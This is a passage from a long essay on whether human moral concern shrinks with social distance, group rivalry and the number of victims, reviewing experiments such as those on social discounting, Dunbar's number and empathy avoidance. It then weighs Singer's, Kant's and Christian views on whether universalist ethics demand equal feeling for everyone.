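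The 40 American students behaved like those in earlier studies. On a scale from 0 to 1, their generosity fell by about 0.07 each time the rank doubled. Among the 200 Bangladeshis and 44 Indonesians, rank had no detectable effect once the researchers had allowed for kinship and need. The raw Indonesian figures showed generosity falling slightly with distance, but this reflected differences in need between the closer and the more distant recipients. In all three places, people gave more to those they considered poorer than themselves than to those they considered better off.

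The participants' own explanations fit these results. Most people at every site mentioned need, but the United States was the only site where most mentioned relationships. In Bangladesh 15% mentioned them, compared with 45% in Indonesia, where nearly all of them were talking about helping family. Bangladeshi villagers also told the researchers that people frown on giving to someone who is not in need, because it looks like a claim to superiority.

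These results are strong evidence against treating the hyperbola as a law of human nature. They are weaker evidence that villagers care equally about everyone, and Tiokhin and colleagues explicitly do not conclude that. Of the 200 Bangladeshis, 160 gave nothing to anybody, although the result was the same among those who gave something. Most of these givers switched back and forth between keeping and giving for the same recipient, perhaps because they thought of their gifts as adding up. The researchers found no sign that this switching hid an effect of distance, but it means villagers may have understood the task differently from students.

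The list may matter more. It stopped at twenty, so the main comparison was between very close and fairly close people, and it left out members of the household. An American student who lives away from home can still list her mother first, but a farmer who lives with his parents, wife and children cannot list any of them. If he keeps the rice, they will presumably eat it, so the "selfish" choice may be the one that most favours the people closest to him.

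Liu and colleagues let 51 Chinese and 51 French students divide sums of 80 to 120 yuan or euros however they liked between themselves and real people they named, instead of giving them forced choices. The students then received a tenth of what they had kept in one round and sent a tenth of what they had given. The Chinese students gave more to the people closest to them than the French students did, and their giving fell more steeply with distance. But the whole difference was in what they gave to relatives. The two groups did not differ significantly in what they gave to people outside the family, at any distance.

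Liu and colleagues call this extra generosity to relatives a "kinship premium", because it exceeds what feelings of closeness alone would predict. Kinship therefore seems to matter separately from affection, and to matter more in some places than in others. The evidence for broader differences between Asia and the West is less consistent. Of the earlier studies they review, two found steeper discounting among Western students, one found it among Japanese students, and others found no significant difference. Their own study is also weaker for the most distant people. Participants could not name anyone at ranks 50 and 100, so the money for those ranks went to a charity project, which is not the same as giving to an acquaintance.

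Discounting studies do not separate familiarity from other reasons for caring about someone. The people at the top of a student's list are familiar, but she also loves them, they are often relatives, and they are likely to help her in return. To isolate familiarity, an experimenter would need someone whom the participant sees constantly but neither likes nor depends on, such as a man who waits at the same bus stop every morning. The studies do not make that comparison, so they support "people care more for those they are close to" much better than "people care more for the familiar".

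### Physical distance

Physical distance is just as hard to isolate. Someone who sees a child drowning in a pond is near the child, but she can also see the danger herself, probably lives in the same town or country, and can be fairly sure that wading in will help. The case of a child who is ill on another continent differs in all these ways. If people feel a weaker duty towards the second child, physical distance may play no part in that.

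In *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation*, Nagel and Waldmann (2013) tried to separate the effect of distance from the effects of how directly someone learns of a victim's need, whether the two belong to the same group, and how effective the help would be. A clean comparison keeps these factors fixed and changes only where the victim is. For example, a man might learn by telephone that a stranger from his own country needs an expensive drug, which a bank transfer will certainly pay for. His duty to help could then be judged with the stranger three miles away and again with the stranger three thousand miles away. Across five experiments on how strongly people feel someone ought to help a stranger in need, Nagel and Waldmann found that distance by itself made no difference.

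Distance also usually comes with other differences. People far away are more likely to be foreigners, news about them is more likely to be indirect, and donors have less reason to trust that help will arrive. The woman who sent twenty pounds after the earthquake may have wondered how much of it would reach anyone. People could therefore do much less for distant strangers even if distance itself didn't matter to them.

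The experiments are about judgements of obligation, which are only one part of moral concern. Someone may think she has the same duty to both strangers and still feel more for the one she could visit in hospital. But if "near" means near in space, people's judgements about what they owe don't support Foerst's claim.

### Teammates and rivals

Group membership can divide people who are equally far away and equally unfamiliar. Cikara, Bruneau and colleagues (2014), in *Their pain gives us pleasure*, showed this with newly invented groups. Online participants answered a few personality questions and were told that they belonged to the Eagles or the Rattlers, though the assignment was random. They then read about small events in other players' lives, such as eating a really good sandwich or sitting in gum on a park bench, and used sliders to rate how good and how bad each event made them feel.

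The researchers told some participants that the two teams were competing for a cash bonus, others that the teams had to work together for it, and the rest that each team could win independently. None of the events affected the bonus. The table gives the difference between participants' feelings towards the two teams as Cohen's d, which is the difference divided by the spread in the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. "n.s." marks differences that were not statistically significant.

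| Reaction | Competing | Independent | Cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling bad about misfortune, more for one's own team | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.12 (n.s.) |
| Feeling good about good fortune, more for one's own team | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Pleasure at misfortune, more for the other team | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.11 (n.s.) |
| Displeasure at good fortune, more for the other team | 0.41 | 0.06 (n.s.) | 0.03 (n.s.) |

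A label that participants had received minutes earlier changed how they felt about a stranger's lunch, but the size of the change depended mostly on rivalry between the teams. The figures may make cooperation look slightly more effective than it was, because the researchers excluded 74 of the original 320 participants for giving the wrong answer about how the teams were related. Nearly all of those excluded mistakenly believed that they were competing, so the cooperating group retained only people who had understood that the two teams were working together.

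A gap between teams could arise because people care especially about their own side or because they care less about the other. To find out which, Cikara and colleagues ran a second experiment with 48 participants in which the teams were competing, and added players who belonged to neither team. Participants felt about as bad for these unaffiliated players as for their own teammates, with a difference of only 0.04. They felt clearly less bad for rivals than for the unaffiliated players, with a difference of 0.57.

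Participants showed as much concern for unaffiliated players as for teammates, and less only for rivals. If concern simply declined with distance, unaffiliated players would have ranked below teammates. A gap between "us" and "them" is therefore not, on its own, evidence of extra concern for "us". However, a team of strangers on the internet is a poor substitute for a family or a nation, so the experiment does not rule out special warmth towards groups that people have belonged to all their lives.

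Another 57 people read the same kind of stories but rated how the players themselves would feel, and they showed no bias between the teams. They apparently understood that a stomach ache is as unpleasant for a Rattler as for an Eagle, which fits the view that people who feel little for someone may still fully recognise that person's mind. The lack of feeling for the rival team persisted after participants heard that their own team had already won, but a diagram that showed members of both teams mixed together in one social network reduced it.

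Rivalry may also help explain why studies of race have conflicting results. Cikara and colleagues describe a brain-scanning study in which white participants responded more strongly to a needle pricking a white face than an Asian face. In another, white participants responded equally to the suffering of white and black people. Cikara and colleagues suggest that the results differ because white Americans stereotype Asians as more competitive. That explanation came after the results and still needs testing, but distance alone does not explain the difference either.

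In *Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm*, Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2017) studied Americans' attitudes to Arabs, Hungarians' attitudes to refugees and Greeks' attitudes to Germans. They measured participants' empathy for their own group and for the other group separately. In all three cases, people with more empathy for the other group were more willing to help it, while those with more empathy for their own group were less willing to help the other, even after the researchers allowed for how empathic each person was in general. These are correlations, so empathy for one's own group may not cause the unwillingness. Still, the findings are a good reason not to treat empathy as a single quantity, or to assume that more of it is better for everyone.

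### One victim and many

In 1987 people donated $700,000 after hearing about Baby Jessica, a small child who had fallen into a well. A psychology blog at Colby College contrasts her case with that of the thousands of nameless babies dying around the world, for whom the money might have done more. Psychologists use the term "identifiable victim effect" for the tendency to help a specific person more than anonymous or statistical ones.

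The story of Baby Jessica is a bad test of whether people care more about a victim who has been identified, because she was also a single child in urgent danger, with a name and a face, and her rescue was on television. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tested a much purer case. People gave more to house a family when the charity had already picked the family from a list than when it was going to pick one later from the same list. Donors had no personal details in either case, so they could not have been responding to a touching story.

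The better-known experiments are in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007). People who had just earned a few dollars could donate some of the money to fight hunger in Africa. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and others read statistics about millions of people. Those who read about Rokia gave more. Encouraging people to think the decision through narrowed this gap, but only because it reduced gifts to Rokia, while gifts in response to the statistics did not rise.

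Later evidence suggests a much smaller effect. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 studies and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. Squaring the correlation shows that identification accounts for a quarter of one per cent of the variation in helping. Cohen's d is about 0.1, half of what psychologists usually call small. The effect was reliable mainly under particular conditions, such as when there was a single victim, when the appeal showed a photograph of a poor child who bore little responsibility for her situation, and when it asked for money.

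Rokia's case closely matches that description. But Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the research of Small and colleagues and found no support for the effect. They estimated that identification explained 0.0% of the variation in giving, with a 95% confidence interval reaching up to 0.3%. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated a different classic experiment with 2,003 Americans and also found no extra giving to a single identified victim.

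The meta-analysis and the replication by Maier and colleagues can be reconciled. Lee and Feeley's average effect, which explains 0.25% of the variation, falls just inside the interval that Maier and colleagues report. The replication is strong evidence against the large effect that made Rokia famous, but not against a very small one. The conditions that Lee and Feeley identify are more doubtful, because they come from sorting existing studies, and an appeal that met most of them had no detectable effect when Maier and colleagues tried it again.

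Putting a name and a face to a victim may therefore raise donations a little, and perhaps more in some appeals than in others, but the effect is not the strong, reliable feature of human sympathy originally claimed. Zhou (2026), in *Psychological Mechanisms and Impacts of the Identifiable Victim Effect*, still describes the contrast between individual victims and anonymous groups as a major paradox of behavioural science, but an effect this hard to detect gives little support for that description.

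The number of victims is separate from whether they are identified, since a charity can identify eight children as easily as one. "Compassion fade" is the tendency to give less help to a large group than to one person with the same needs. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, found that people helped less as the group of victims grew. Compassion fade has stronger support than the identifiable victim effect.

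A donor who gives £20 to an appeal for one child and £20 to an appeal for eight has not become less generous. Her gift falls from £20 to £2.50 per child, so she has not taken the extra children into account, but they have not reduced her concern. Only a donor who gives the eight less than £20 shows that adding victims can make people do less overall. Either donor might also have a practical reason, since £20 may solve one child's problem but can feel like nothing against a famine.

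### What money and sliders measure

Foerst's second claim is best supported for friends and relatives, though the findings from villagers in Bangladesh and Indonesia give reason to doubt that everyone ranks people as American students do. It is weakest for physical distance. Among groups, rivals, who may live next door, received the least concern, and unaffiliated strangers received as much as teammates. Saying that people care more for those they love and less for those they compete with would fit the evidence better than saying that they care more for the near and familiar.

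Even that version depends on what researchers count as caring. Jones and Rachlin asked who should get a windfall, without suggesting that anyone on the list needed it. People behave differently when someone will otherwise suffer. *Social discounting of pain* describes experiments in which participants accepted pain themselves to spare an anonymous person they would never meet again. Some experiments even found people paying more to relieve someone else's pain than a similar pain of their own. A formula that gives strangers' outcomes less weight than one's own predicts the opposite. The student who would give up only $12.50 for person 100 might therefore refuse any sum to let that person take an electric shock in her place.

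Donations also depend on what donors can afford, whether they trust the charity and what they think other people expect of them. Two people with the same concern for a stranger will give different amounts if one of them has rent due. Rating feelings on a slider avoids this problem because it costs nothing, but that also means the rating doesn't show what anyone would sacrifice. Participants who felt worse about an Eagle's bad day than a Rattler's might still have helped either of them.

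Neither measure captures how much people think others matter. On both measures, the woman who grieved for her dog cared far more about the dog than about the earthquake, although she would have called the earthquake the worse event.

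## Whether people can widen their concern

Experiments on distance and group membership measure how much people feel and give, but they don't show whether people could feel or give more. Many people explain their indifference to strangers by saying that nobody can care about everyone. They might mean that the human mind has a fixed limit, as it does for the number of digits someone can hold in memory. They might mean that caring takes effort or money that people would rather not give. Or they might be describing a habit, which training or different institutions could change. Any of these could be true of the woman who was calm about the earthquake, and her donation of twenty pounds doesn't show which.

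### Dunbar's number

The best-known candidate for a fixed limit comes from the evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar. Monkeys and apes need to keep track of the other members of their group, and species with a relatively large neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, tend to live in larger groups. In *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992), Dunbar suggested that the number of neurons in the neocortex limits how much information an animal can process, and therefore how many relationships it can monitor at once. He fitted a line to the primate data and extended it to humans, which gave a predicted group size of 147.8 people, with a 95% confidence interval from about 100 to 231. Hunter-gatherer communities turned out to be about that size, and the figure, usually rounded to 150, became known as Dunbar's number.

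Dunbar's number, 150 meaningful relationships, is one layer of a larger structure. According to *Robin Dunbar Explains Why His 'Number' Still Counts* (Dunbar, 2021), people can keep up about five intimate friendships, and each further layer is about three times as large as the one inside it. The outermost layer contains up to 1,500 people whom someone knows by name. Dunbar reports finding the same sizes in telephone records, Christmas card lists, church congregations and the villages of the Domesday Book, the eleventh-century survey of England.

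Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, repeated Dunbar's calculation with newer data and statistical methods that allow for how closely the species are related. One family of methods predicted human groups of between 69 and 109 people, and another predicted between 16 and 42. The 95% intervals were very wide. The model they considered the best test of Dunbar's hypothesis predicted 69 people, with an interval from about 4 to 292. They also point out that all these figures, including Dunbar's 150, are averages, so many groups would be larger and 150 would not be a ceiling even if it were correct. The Swedish Tax Authority reorganised its offices to stay below 150 people, and Lindenfors and colleagues note that this assumes the staff have no friends or family outside work.

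Dunbar replied that his critics had fitted the line with the wrong method. They used least squares, the usual method, which suits experiments where the researcher sets the values on the horizontal axis exactly. Here that axis shows brain size, which nobody set, and he argues that least squares then makes the slope much too shallow. On the same data, least squares predicts a group of 71, while the method he prefers predicts 158. He may be right about the slope, but a prediction that more than doubles with the choice of method is a poor basis for a limit on the human mind, and he does not address the width of the intervals. Direct counts of people's friends and contacts are better evidence than a line fitted to data on monkeys, and Lindenfors and colleagues cite a series of such counts that gave other numbers.

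Close relationships must still have some limit, because friendship takes time and nobody has time for ten thousand friends. Concern need not have the same limit, because it doesn't require both people to maintain it and remember each other, as a relationship does. A surgeon may operate on several thousand strangers during her career and consider the interests of each, though she couldn't name most of them a year later. Someone who thinks every child should have clean water is including hundreds of millions of children in one judgement. Dunbar himself says that his number applies to relationships of some quality, not to acquaintances.

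Dunbar's limit of 150 relationships also can't explain social discounting. Jones and Rachlin's participants ranked only a hundred people, which is within the limit, and what they would give up for each person had already fallen steeply by the tenth. The limit is more relevant to assigned personhood, at least if that requires enough attachment to grieve when someone dies.

### What a wider moral view costs

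Counting strangers in a judgement may have a limit of its own, since thinking also takes time and attention. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, set out a mathematical model of this limit. In their model, the breadth of someone's moral view is the number of individuals or groups she distinguishes, plus the number of connections she sees between them. Its depth is how many steps ahead she traces the consequences of an action. In the simplest version, both have to fit within a fixed capacity:

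αb + βbH^p ≤ B

Here b is breadth, H is depth and B is the total capacity. Keeping each item in mind uses α of that capacity. The amount used to follow an item through time depends on β, and p, which is at least 1, determines how quickly that amount grows as a person looks further ahead. Suppose that α, β and p are all 1 and the capacity is 120. Someone who distinguishes 10 items can look 11 steps ahead. With 20 items she can look 5 steps ahead, and with 40 only 2.

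People with sound values can still make worse decisions when they look less far ahead. Kanwal and colleagues imagine an online network with two extremists, two moderates and one user who connects the two pairs. A moderator who looks two steps ahead will sanction the connecting user along with the extremists, because this quickly stops the extremism from spreading. A moderator who looks ten steps ahead will sanction only the extremists, because resentment from such a well-connected user would eventually reach everyone. But a moderator who has grouped the connecting user with the extremists cannot choose the better policy, however far ahead he looks, because in the model he must treat everyone in a group alike.

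However, lumping people together does not leave anyone out. Breadth in this model measures how many distinctions someone makes, and a single group can have any number of members. The woman reading about the earthquake can consider all four thousand dead as one group with very little effort, but she cannot consider them one by one, with their different families and plans. So the model supports a limit on how individually people can think about large numbers of others, which is much easier to believe than a limit on how many others they can take into account.

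Kanwal and colleagues offer no new data, and they chose this cost formula partly because it is easy to work with. They also allow that a person can use the same capacity better, for example by finding a more useful way to group people, and that institutions or technology can increase capacity. A relief agency with a thousand staff can distinguish far more victims than one donor can.

### Compassion and empathy that people avoid

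People may also feel less for large groups because they hold their feelings back. Cameron and Payne (2011), in *Escaping Affect*, argued that people expect caring about many victims to be expensive or overwhelming, so they stop themselves from feeling much in the first place. If so, larger numbers of victims should reduce compassion mainly when people have a reason to avoid feeling it and are good at managing their emotions.

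In their first experiment, 120 students saw photographs of either one child or eight children from Darfur, a war-torn region of Sudan, with names and ages. Half the students were told to expect a question about how much they would donate. Students who were not told this felt more compassion for eight children than for one. Those who expected the question felt more compassion for one child than for eight, but the difference was not statistically significant.

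In the second experiment, sixty students used a slider to show how upset they felt, second by second, while they looked at one, four or eight children for a minute. They then answered a questionnaire about how well they control their emotions when upset. Students who were good at this reported less distress when there were more victims, while the number of victims made no significant difference to those who were bad at it. The skilled students' distress over the larger groups stayed fairly low throughout the minute. If they had felt a surge of distress and suppressed it, their ratings would have risen and then fallen, so Cameron and Payne took this to mean that the students had prevented the feeling from developing.

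In the third experiment, the researchers told some students to stay detached and others to let themselves feel whatever came. The detached students were less upset about eight children than about one, while the others showed no significant difference. This suggests that holding back causes the drop, though the most direct comparison does not support that conclusion. Among students who had all seen eight children, the detached and undetached groups did not differ significantly in how upset they were.

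These experiments were small, and a much larger repeat of the first did not reproduce its result. *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues, 2022) repeated it online with 1,177 Americans. Participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not the researchers had told them to expect a question about donating. The warning seems to have had little effect on what people expected. About 67% of those who received it expected the question, but so did about 59% of the others, presumably because photographs of suffering children usually come with a request for money. The predicted pattern also failed to appear when the researchers compared people by what they said they had expected. People who expected the question reported slightly more compassion than those who did not.

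Hagman and colleagues also gave some participants a short version of the questionnaire about managing emotions. Skilled and unskilled participants did not differ in how they responded to the number of children. This removes much of the support for the claim about skill, although the study did not exactly repeat the second experiment, since it used ratings made afterwards instead of a moving slider. Paul Slovic, who co-wrote the paper, is a leading defender of the rival view that emotions simply respond poorly to large numbers. The result does little to support that view either, because compassion rose with the number of children, so the experiment cannot show why it falls in other studies.

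Better evidence that people avoid the effort of empathising comes from experiments that let them choose whether to do it. In *Empathy Is Hard Work* (2019), Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues asked people to choose repeatedly between two decks of cards, each of which led to a photograph of a stranger. With one deck, participants had to try to feel what the stranger was feeling and describe it, while with the other they described visible features such as the stranger's age and sex. A timer kept them on each card for the same minimum time, so they could not finish sooner by choosing the easier deck. Across 11 studies with 1,204 participants, people chose the empathy deck about 36% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference.

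Several variations narrow down the reason:

- People avoided the empathy deck even when the strangers were smiling, so they were not just protecting themselves from distress.
- They avoided it when both decks required three words about the stranger's emotion and differed only in whether they had to share it.
- When both decks required empathy, for three seconds or for ten, they preferred three.

Nobody asked participants to help the strangers, so they did not need to avoid empathy to save money either. In one study they also made hypothetical choices about pay, and on average they valued an empathy card that paid $2.00 the same as a descriptive card that paid $1.61. The 39-cent difference is a rough estimate of how much pay they would give up to avoid the effort. Participants who found empathy harder, more unpleasant or less successful chose it less often. Bohn's *People Often Avoid Feeling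 Compassion for Others* describes later work by Scheffer, Cameron and Inzlicht, who reported that people similarly avoided compassion, the warm concern that people feel for someone who suffers.

The avoidance disappeared when people thought they were good at empathy. In two of the studies, Cameron and colleagues gave participants invented scores after a few practice rounds. Those told that they were better than 95% of people at empathy, but only average at description, chose the empathy deck 48% and 51% of the time. Those told the reverse chose it 22% and 33% of the time. A fixed inability to empathize would not disappear after false feedback. But the feedback changed two things at once, because it rated one skill as exceptional and the other as average. Even people who believed that empathy was by far their stronger skill only stopped avoiding it and did not come to prefer it.

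People also rarely meet someone through a photograph without a story. When an additional study described positive and negative events in people's lives, participants chose empathy more often than detachment and felt they were better at it. The experiments tested only empathy for strangers, and Cameron and colleagues expect that people may seek out empathy with their relatives. Sharing a feeling is also only one form of moral concern. For example, a tired nurse may choose not to imagine her patient's fear and still bring the painkillers on time.

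### How widely different people draw the circle

If the human mind set the same narrow limit for everyone, people would differ little in how widely their concern extends. The Moral Expansiveness Scale measures these differences. In *Moral expansiveness*, Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016) gave participants a list of 30 entities, from family members and foreigners to murderers, chimpanzees, fish and trees, and asked them to place each in one of four zones. The inner circle is for entities that deserve the highest concern and whose welfare the participant accepts a duty to look after. The outer circle is for moderate concern, and the fringe is for minimal concern without any duty. Anything outside the boundary deserves no concern. The zones score 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, so totals run from 0 to 90.

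In a first sample of 117 Americans, the average score was 44, and the highest and lowest scores were 67 points apart. Family and friends ranked first, followed by other members of the participant's own group. Stigmatised people and outsiders ranked above all the animals, but villains came last, below plants. Age, sex, religion and political views had no significant relationship with the total score, though a modest one could have gone undetected in such a small sample.

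The total score combines how many entities someone includes with how much concern each receives, so people with the same total can differ greatly. Someone who puts 15 entities in the inner circle and leaves the other 15 outside scores 45. So does someone who puts 15 in the outer circle and 15 on the fringe, excluding none. The average also varied between samples recruited through the same website, from 44 in the first study to 54 in the second and 45 in the third, so a score should not be read as an exact measurement of anyone's moral circle.

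Placing a refugee in the inner circle also requires no sacrifice, so Crimston and colleagues asked participants what they would sacrifice. High scorers said they were more willing to give a kidney to people outside their family, including a refugee and a convicted murderer. In another study, participants imagined a dictator who would spare a threatened group if someone volunteered to die in its place. They said how many members would have to be at risk before they volunteered, for groups ranging from people in their home town to ants and coral reefs. High scorers were more willing to die, even after the researchers took account of empathy, moral values and 15 other characteristics. The link was modest, and people can easily say in an online questionnaire that they would die for a group.

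Some people donate a kidney to a stranger, undergoing major surgery for someone they may never meet. Abigail Marsh, a psychologist at Georgetown University, has studied these donors. In the social discounting task, the amount they would give up fell less steeply with distance than it did for other people, so their k in the formula was smaller. Their answers fit the real sacrifice they made, which makes it harder to dismiss those answers as empty claims about imaginary money.

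The donors show that some people can make a large sacrifice for a stranger, but not that everyone else could learn to do so. Donors who discount strangers less may have done so since childhood or only since donating, and comparing them with other people cannot show which. Similarly, scores on the Moral Expansiveness Scale vary widely between people, but each person's score could still be fixed. Looking at the same society at different times helps show whether concern can change.

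### Whether the moral circle has expanded

Peter Singer, the philosopher who defends equal consideration, argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that concern for others began with relatives and members of one's own group, and that reasoning has since extended it to more people. People who live together have to justify their conduct to one another, and "because it suits me" will not persuade anyone else. They need reasons a neighbour could accept, so they can't treat their own interests as more important than the neighbour's just because they are their own. Once they accept this, they have to explain why the argument should apply only within their community. Singer thinks they will find no good reason to limit it to any community, country or species.

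Crimston and colleagues cite recent signs that moral concern is expanding. In 2008, Spain took steps towards granting great apes a right to life and freedom from torture. In 2012, New Zealand agreed to recognise the Whanganui River as a legal person with its own rights and interests. In a later review, *Toward a Psychology of Moral Expansiveness*, Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues write that modern people extend concern to beings their ancestors would never have considered. Changes this large within a few generations are too quick for evolution to have altered the brain, so the earlier limits on concern were not fixed limits of the mind.

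The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *The Narrowing Circle* that people who see only an expansion of moral concern overlook the beings that modern societies have excluded, such as gods, ancestors and sacred animals. Many societies believed that they owed the dead food, obedience and regular attention. Singer can fairly easily reply that a man who stops leaving rice for his dead grandfather because he no longer believes that the dead get hungry still thinks that hunger matters.

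The reply does not work for people whose existence and suffering nobody doubted. Jews in Germany had equal citizenship from 1871, and the Nazi government took it away in 1935, before it set out to murder them. Their neighbours had not discovered any new fact about them. Germans had not lost the ability to reason either, since officials and lawyers reasoned carefully about how to define and exclude Jews. Farm animals are a different kind of exception, because opinion and law can become more generous while the treatment of most of the animals gets worse. Countries have passed more laws against cruelty while raising far more animals in crowded sheds.

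Singer can accept all this and still maintain that the long-term trend is outwards. But the reversals count against the idea that reasoning is enough to widen the circle of concern or to keep it wide. Expansion and contraction both indicate that the size of the circle depends heavily on politics and habit, since it can shrink within a few years under one government and widen again under another.

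### Protecting strangers without feeling close to them

A society can function without its members caring about each other. The Maclean's article *How socializing led proto humans to develop language and culture* describes Dunbar's 150 as the number of people who can live together stably without police or representative institutions. Whatever the right number is, a city of five million far exceeds it, and most of its residents still live together peacefully. Lindenfors and colleagues quote a criticism by the anthropologist Jan de Ruiter and his co-authors, who say Dunbar ignores the practices and social structures that people develop to make up for their mental limits.

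Law protects people whether or not others care about them. A shopkeeper who detests a customer still may not hit him, and the police should investigate if she does. The officer is paid to do so and has a procedure to follow, and the risk of being investigated gives the shopkeeper a reason to control herself even when she feels no sympathy.

Help funded by taxes does not depend on how the giver feels at the time. A charity has to persuade each donor repeatedly, usually with a photograph, and the donor can look away. A taxpayer who supports public hospitals makes one decision at an election, and the money leaves her wages every month whether she is moved or not. It pays for the treatment of people she will never hear about, including some she would dislike. Tax also removes a common reason for not giving, the suspicion that nobody else will. She may be willing to pay her share of a hospital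 when everyone pays, though she would never send it a cheque on her own.

Rights give strangers a way to get help without relying on sympathy, which is especially useful to people who are bad at attracting it. Suppose a friendless old man loses his housing benefit through a clerical error. He would have to make somebody feel sorry for him if the benefit were a gift, but a right to it lets him appeal, and the official who hears the appeal has to apply the rules regardless of how likeable the man is.

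Law can also extend the effects of closeness to people who do not feel it. The Māori people of the Whanganui River, for example, regard it as an ancestor. Most other New Zealanders have no such bond with the river, but its legal personhood obliges them to respect its interests.

These arrangements still need some concern to get started. People have to vote for the hospital and put up with the tax, and they can later vote for a government that takes both away. But this concern is less demanding than the kind in the card experiments. A voter has to take strangers into account in her judgement and occasionally act on it. She does not have to spend ten seconds sharing each patient's feelings, which people in the experiments often declined to do for the person in a single photograph.

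The protection is also much weaker across borders. A resident who loses a benefit can go to court, and a citizen can vote against the minister who cut it. Earthquake survivors abroad may receive help from the same country's aid budget, but they usually have no right to the money and no vote in its elections. They therefore depend on how much its voters are willing to do for people they will never meet.

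## Whether universal moral theories ask for the impossible

A voter who wants to cut the aid budget need not think that foreigners matter less than her neighbours. She may say that she cannot care about millions of people she will never meet, so there is no point in telling her that she ought to. Her remark contains an argument against universalism:

1. Universalism requires people to have equal concern for everyone.
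2. People cannot have equal concern for everyone.
3. Nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do.
4. So universalism is false, or at least sets no real duty.

The two halves of the conclusion are less closely connected than they seem. A lighthouse keeper without a boat cannot rescue the crew of a sinking ship, so he has no duty to row out to them, but the sailors matter as much as they would if he had a boat. Universalism is a view about moral status, so it could be true even if nobody were able to act on it. A critic might answer that equal status is meaningless if it gives nobody any duties. But it still explains why the keeper should ask for a boat so that he can rescue the next crew.

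The argument therefore threatens universal duties more than equal status. Even against universal duties, it works only if "concern" means the same thing in the first two premises. Concern can mean feeling for others, counting them in a judgement or acting for them, and a theory that requires one of these equally for everyone may not require the other two.

### Equal consideration, respect and love of neighbour

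In *Practical Ethics*, Peter Singer imagines finding two earthquake victims when he has only two doses of morphine. One has a crushed leg and is in agony, while the other has a gashed thigh and is in slight pain. Giving them one dose each would be equal treatment, but Singer thinks equal consideration favours giving both to the person with the crushed leg, because even the second dose would relieve more pain there than it would for the other victim. He does not need to feel the same about both victims to reach this conclusion. If the one with the gashed thigh were his friend, he would probably feel more for the friend but could still see who needed the morphine.

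Many utilitarians go further and hold that the right act is always the one with the best results overall, whoever benefits. On their view, the woman whose dog died should have sent the two thousand pounds abroad if it would have prevented more suffering there than the operation did. This is a severe demand, and it requires giving everyone equal weight in action as well as in judgement. But she could have met it by transferring the money, even while grieving only for the dog.

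In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a friend of humanity whose own grief has extinguished his sympathy for other people. He still helps them because it is his duty, and Kant thinks his help has true moral worth only now. That claim remains controversial, and most readers would prefer a friend who helped them out of affection. But a reply to the argument against universalism doesn't depend on Kant's claim about worth. It requires only that the man can help people without feeling sympathy for them.

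Kant uses the same distinction to interpret the biblical command to love one's neighbour, and even one's enemy. He takes it to require "practical" love, which means doing good to others out of duty, even if one strongly dislikes them. Love as an inclination cannot be commanded, he writes, because nobody can produce it at will. Kant had therefore already accepted that people can't be required to feel equally for everyone, and he built his ethics without that requirement.

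His later work complicates this. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, published twelve years after the *Groundwork*, he calls a duty to love "an absurdity" but also lists several duties of love. In *Kantian Practical Love*, Fahmy (2010) argues that practical love in this later book is more than a policy of helping. She points out that Kant counts envy and delight in others' misfortunes as vices even when they lead to no action. A man who sends money to his neighbours but is secretly pleased when their business fails has not really made their happiness one of his aims. On her reading, people have a duty to cultivate a benevolent disposition, so that they come to take satisfaction in others' well-being. Her example is someone glad to learn that rain has fallen on a distant region after a drought.

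So feeling still matters, but as something to work towards. Kant says in the *Critique of Practical Reason* that the command to love one's neighbour can only tell people to strive for the right disposition, since nobody can simply decide to have it. He also wrote that someone who often helps others, and succeeds, eventually comes to love the people he has helped. This may be true of a nurse and her patients, but it is less likely to be true of a donor who gives by standing order to villagers he never sees. Either way, people can strive for benevolence, and Fahmy's account does not require the resulting benevolence to be equally strong towards everybody.

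Kantian universalism requires equality mainly in respect. A person can respect the rights of eight billion people at once, since he can refrain from cheating or killing any of them. Helping people, by contrast, takes time and money. Baron and Fahmy, in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*, quote Kant's statement that the moral law cannot specify precisely how people should act for others' happiness or how much they should do. This leaves people a lot of discretion, though philosophers disagree about how much.

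Formosa and Sticker's *Kant and the Demandingness of the Virtue of Beneficence* shows how widely readings of Kant's duty to help others can differ. Kant's best-known test asks whether someone could will that everybody act on the same principle. It rules out never helping anyone, because a person who willed that would give up all hope of help for himself. But as Formosa and Sticker point out, it seems to permit planning to help somebody only once in a lifetime. Elsewhere Kant says that each person must try, as far as he can, to further the ends of others, which sounds very demanding. Formosa and Sticker settle on a moderate duty, under which people may put their own projects first, but doing more for others is more virtuous and indifference is a vice. On this reading, the woman was not obliged to put the earthquake victims before her dog, but she would have been at fault if the four thousand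 deaths had meant nothing to her.

Kant also doubted that the rich should take much credit for their gifts. He thought most of them could afford to be generous only because unjust governments had favoured some people over others, and he asked whether their help deserved to be called beneficence at all. If he was right, some of what people now call charity is closer to repaying a debt, which people can do without feeling warmly towards those they owe.

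Christian universalism looks like the best case for the first premise, because its central command uses the word "love". In the parable of the Good Samaritan, the hero does feel pity for the injured man, but the man is lying in front of him. When Jesus tells his questioner to go and do likewise, most of what the questioner can copy is conduct, such as bandaging wounds, taking a stranger to an inn and paying the bill. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas explicitly rejected the idea that Christians should love everyone equally strongly. He held that they should wish everybody the same good, eternal happiness, but love those closest to them more intensely.

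So none of these theories requires people to feel equally strongly about everyone. Some preachers and campaigners do require this, and the argument is a fair reply to them.

### The earthquake in China

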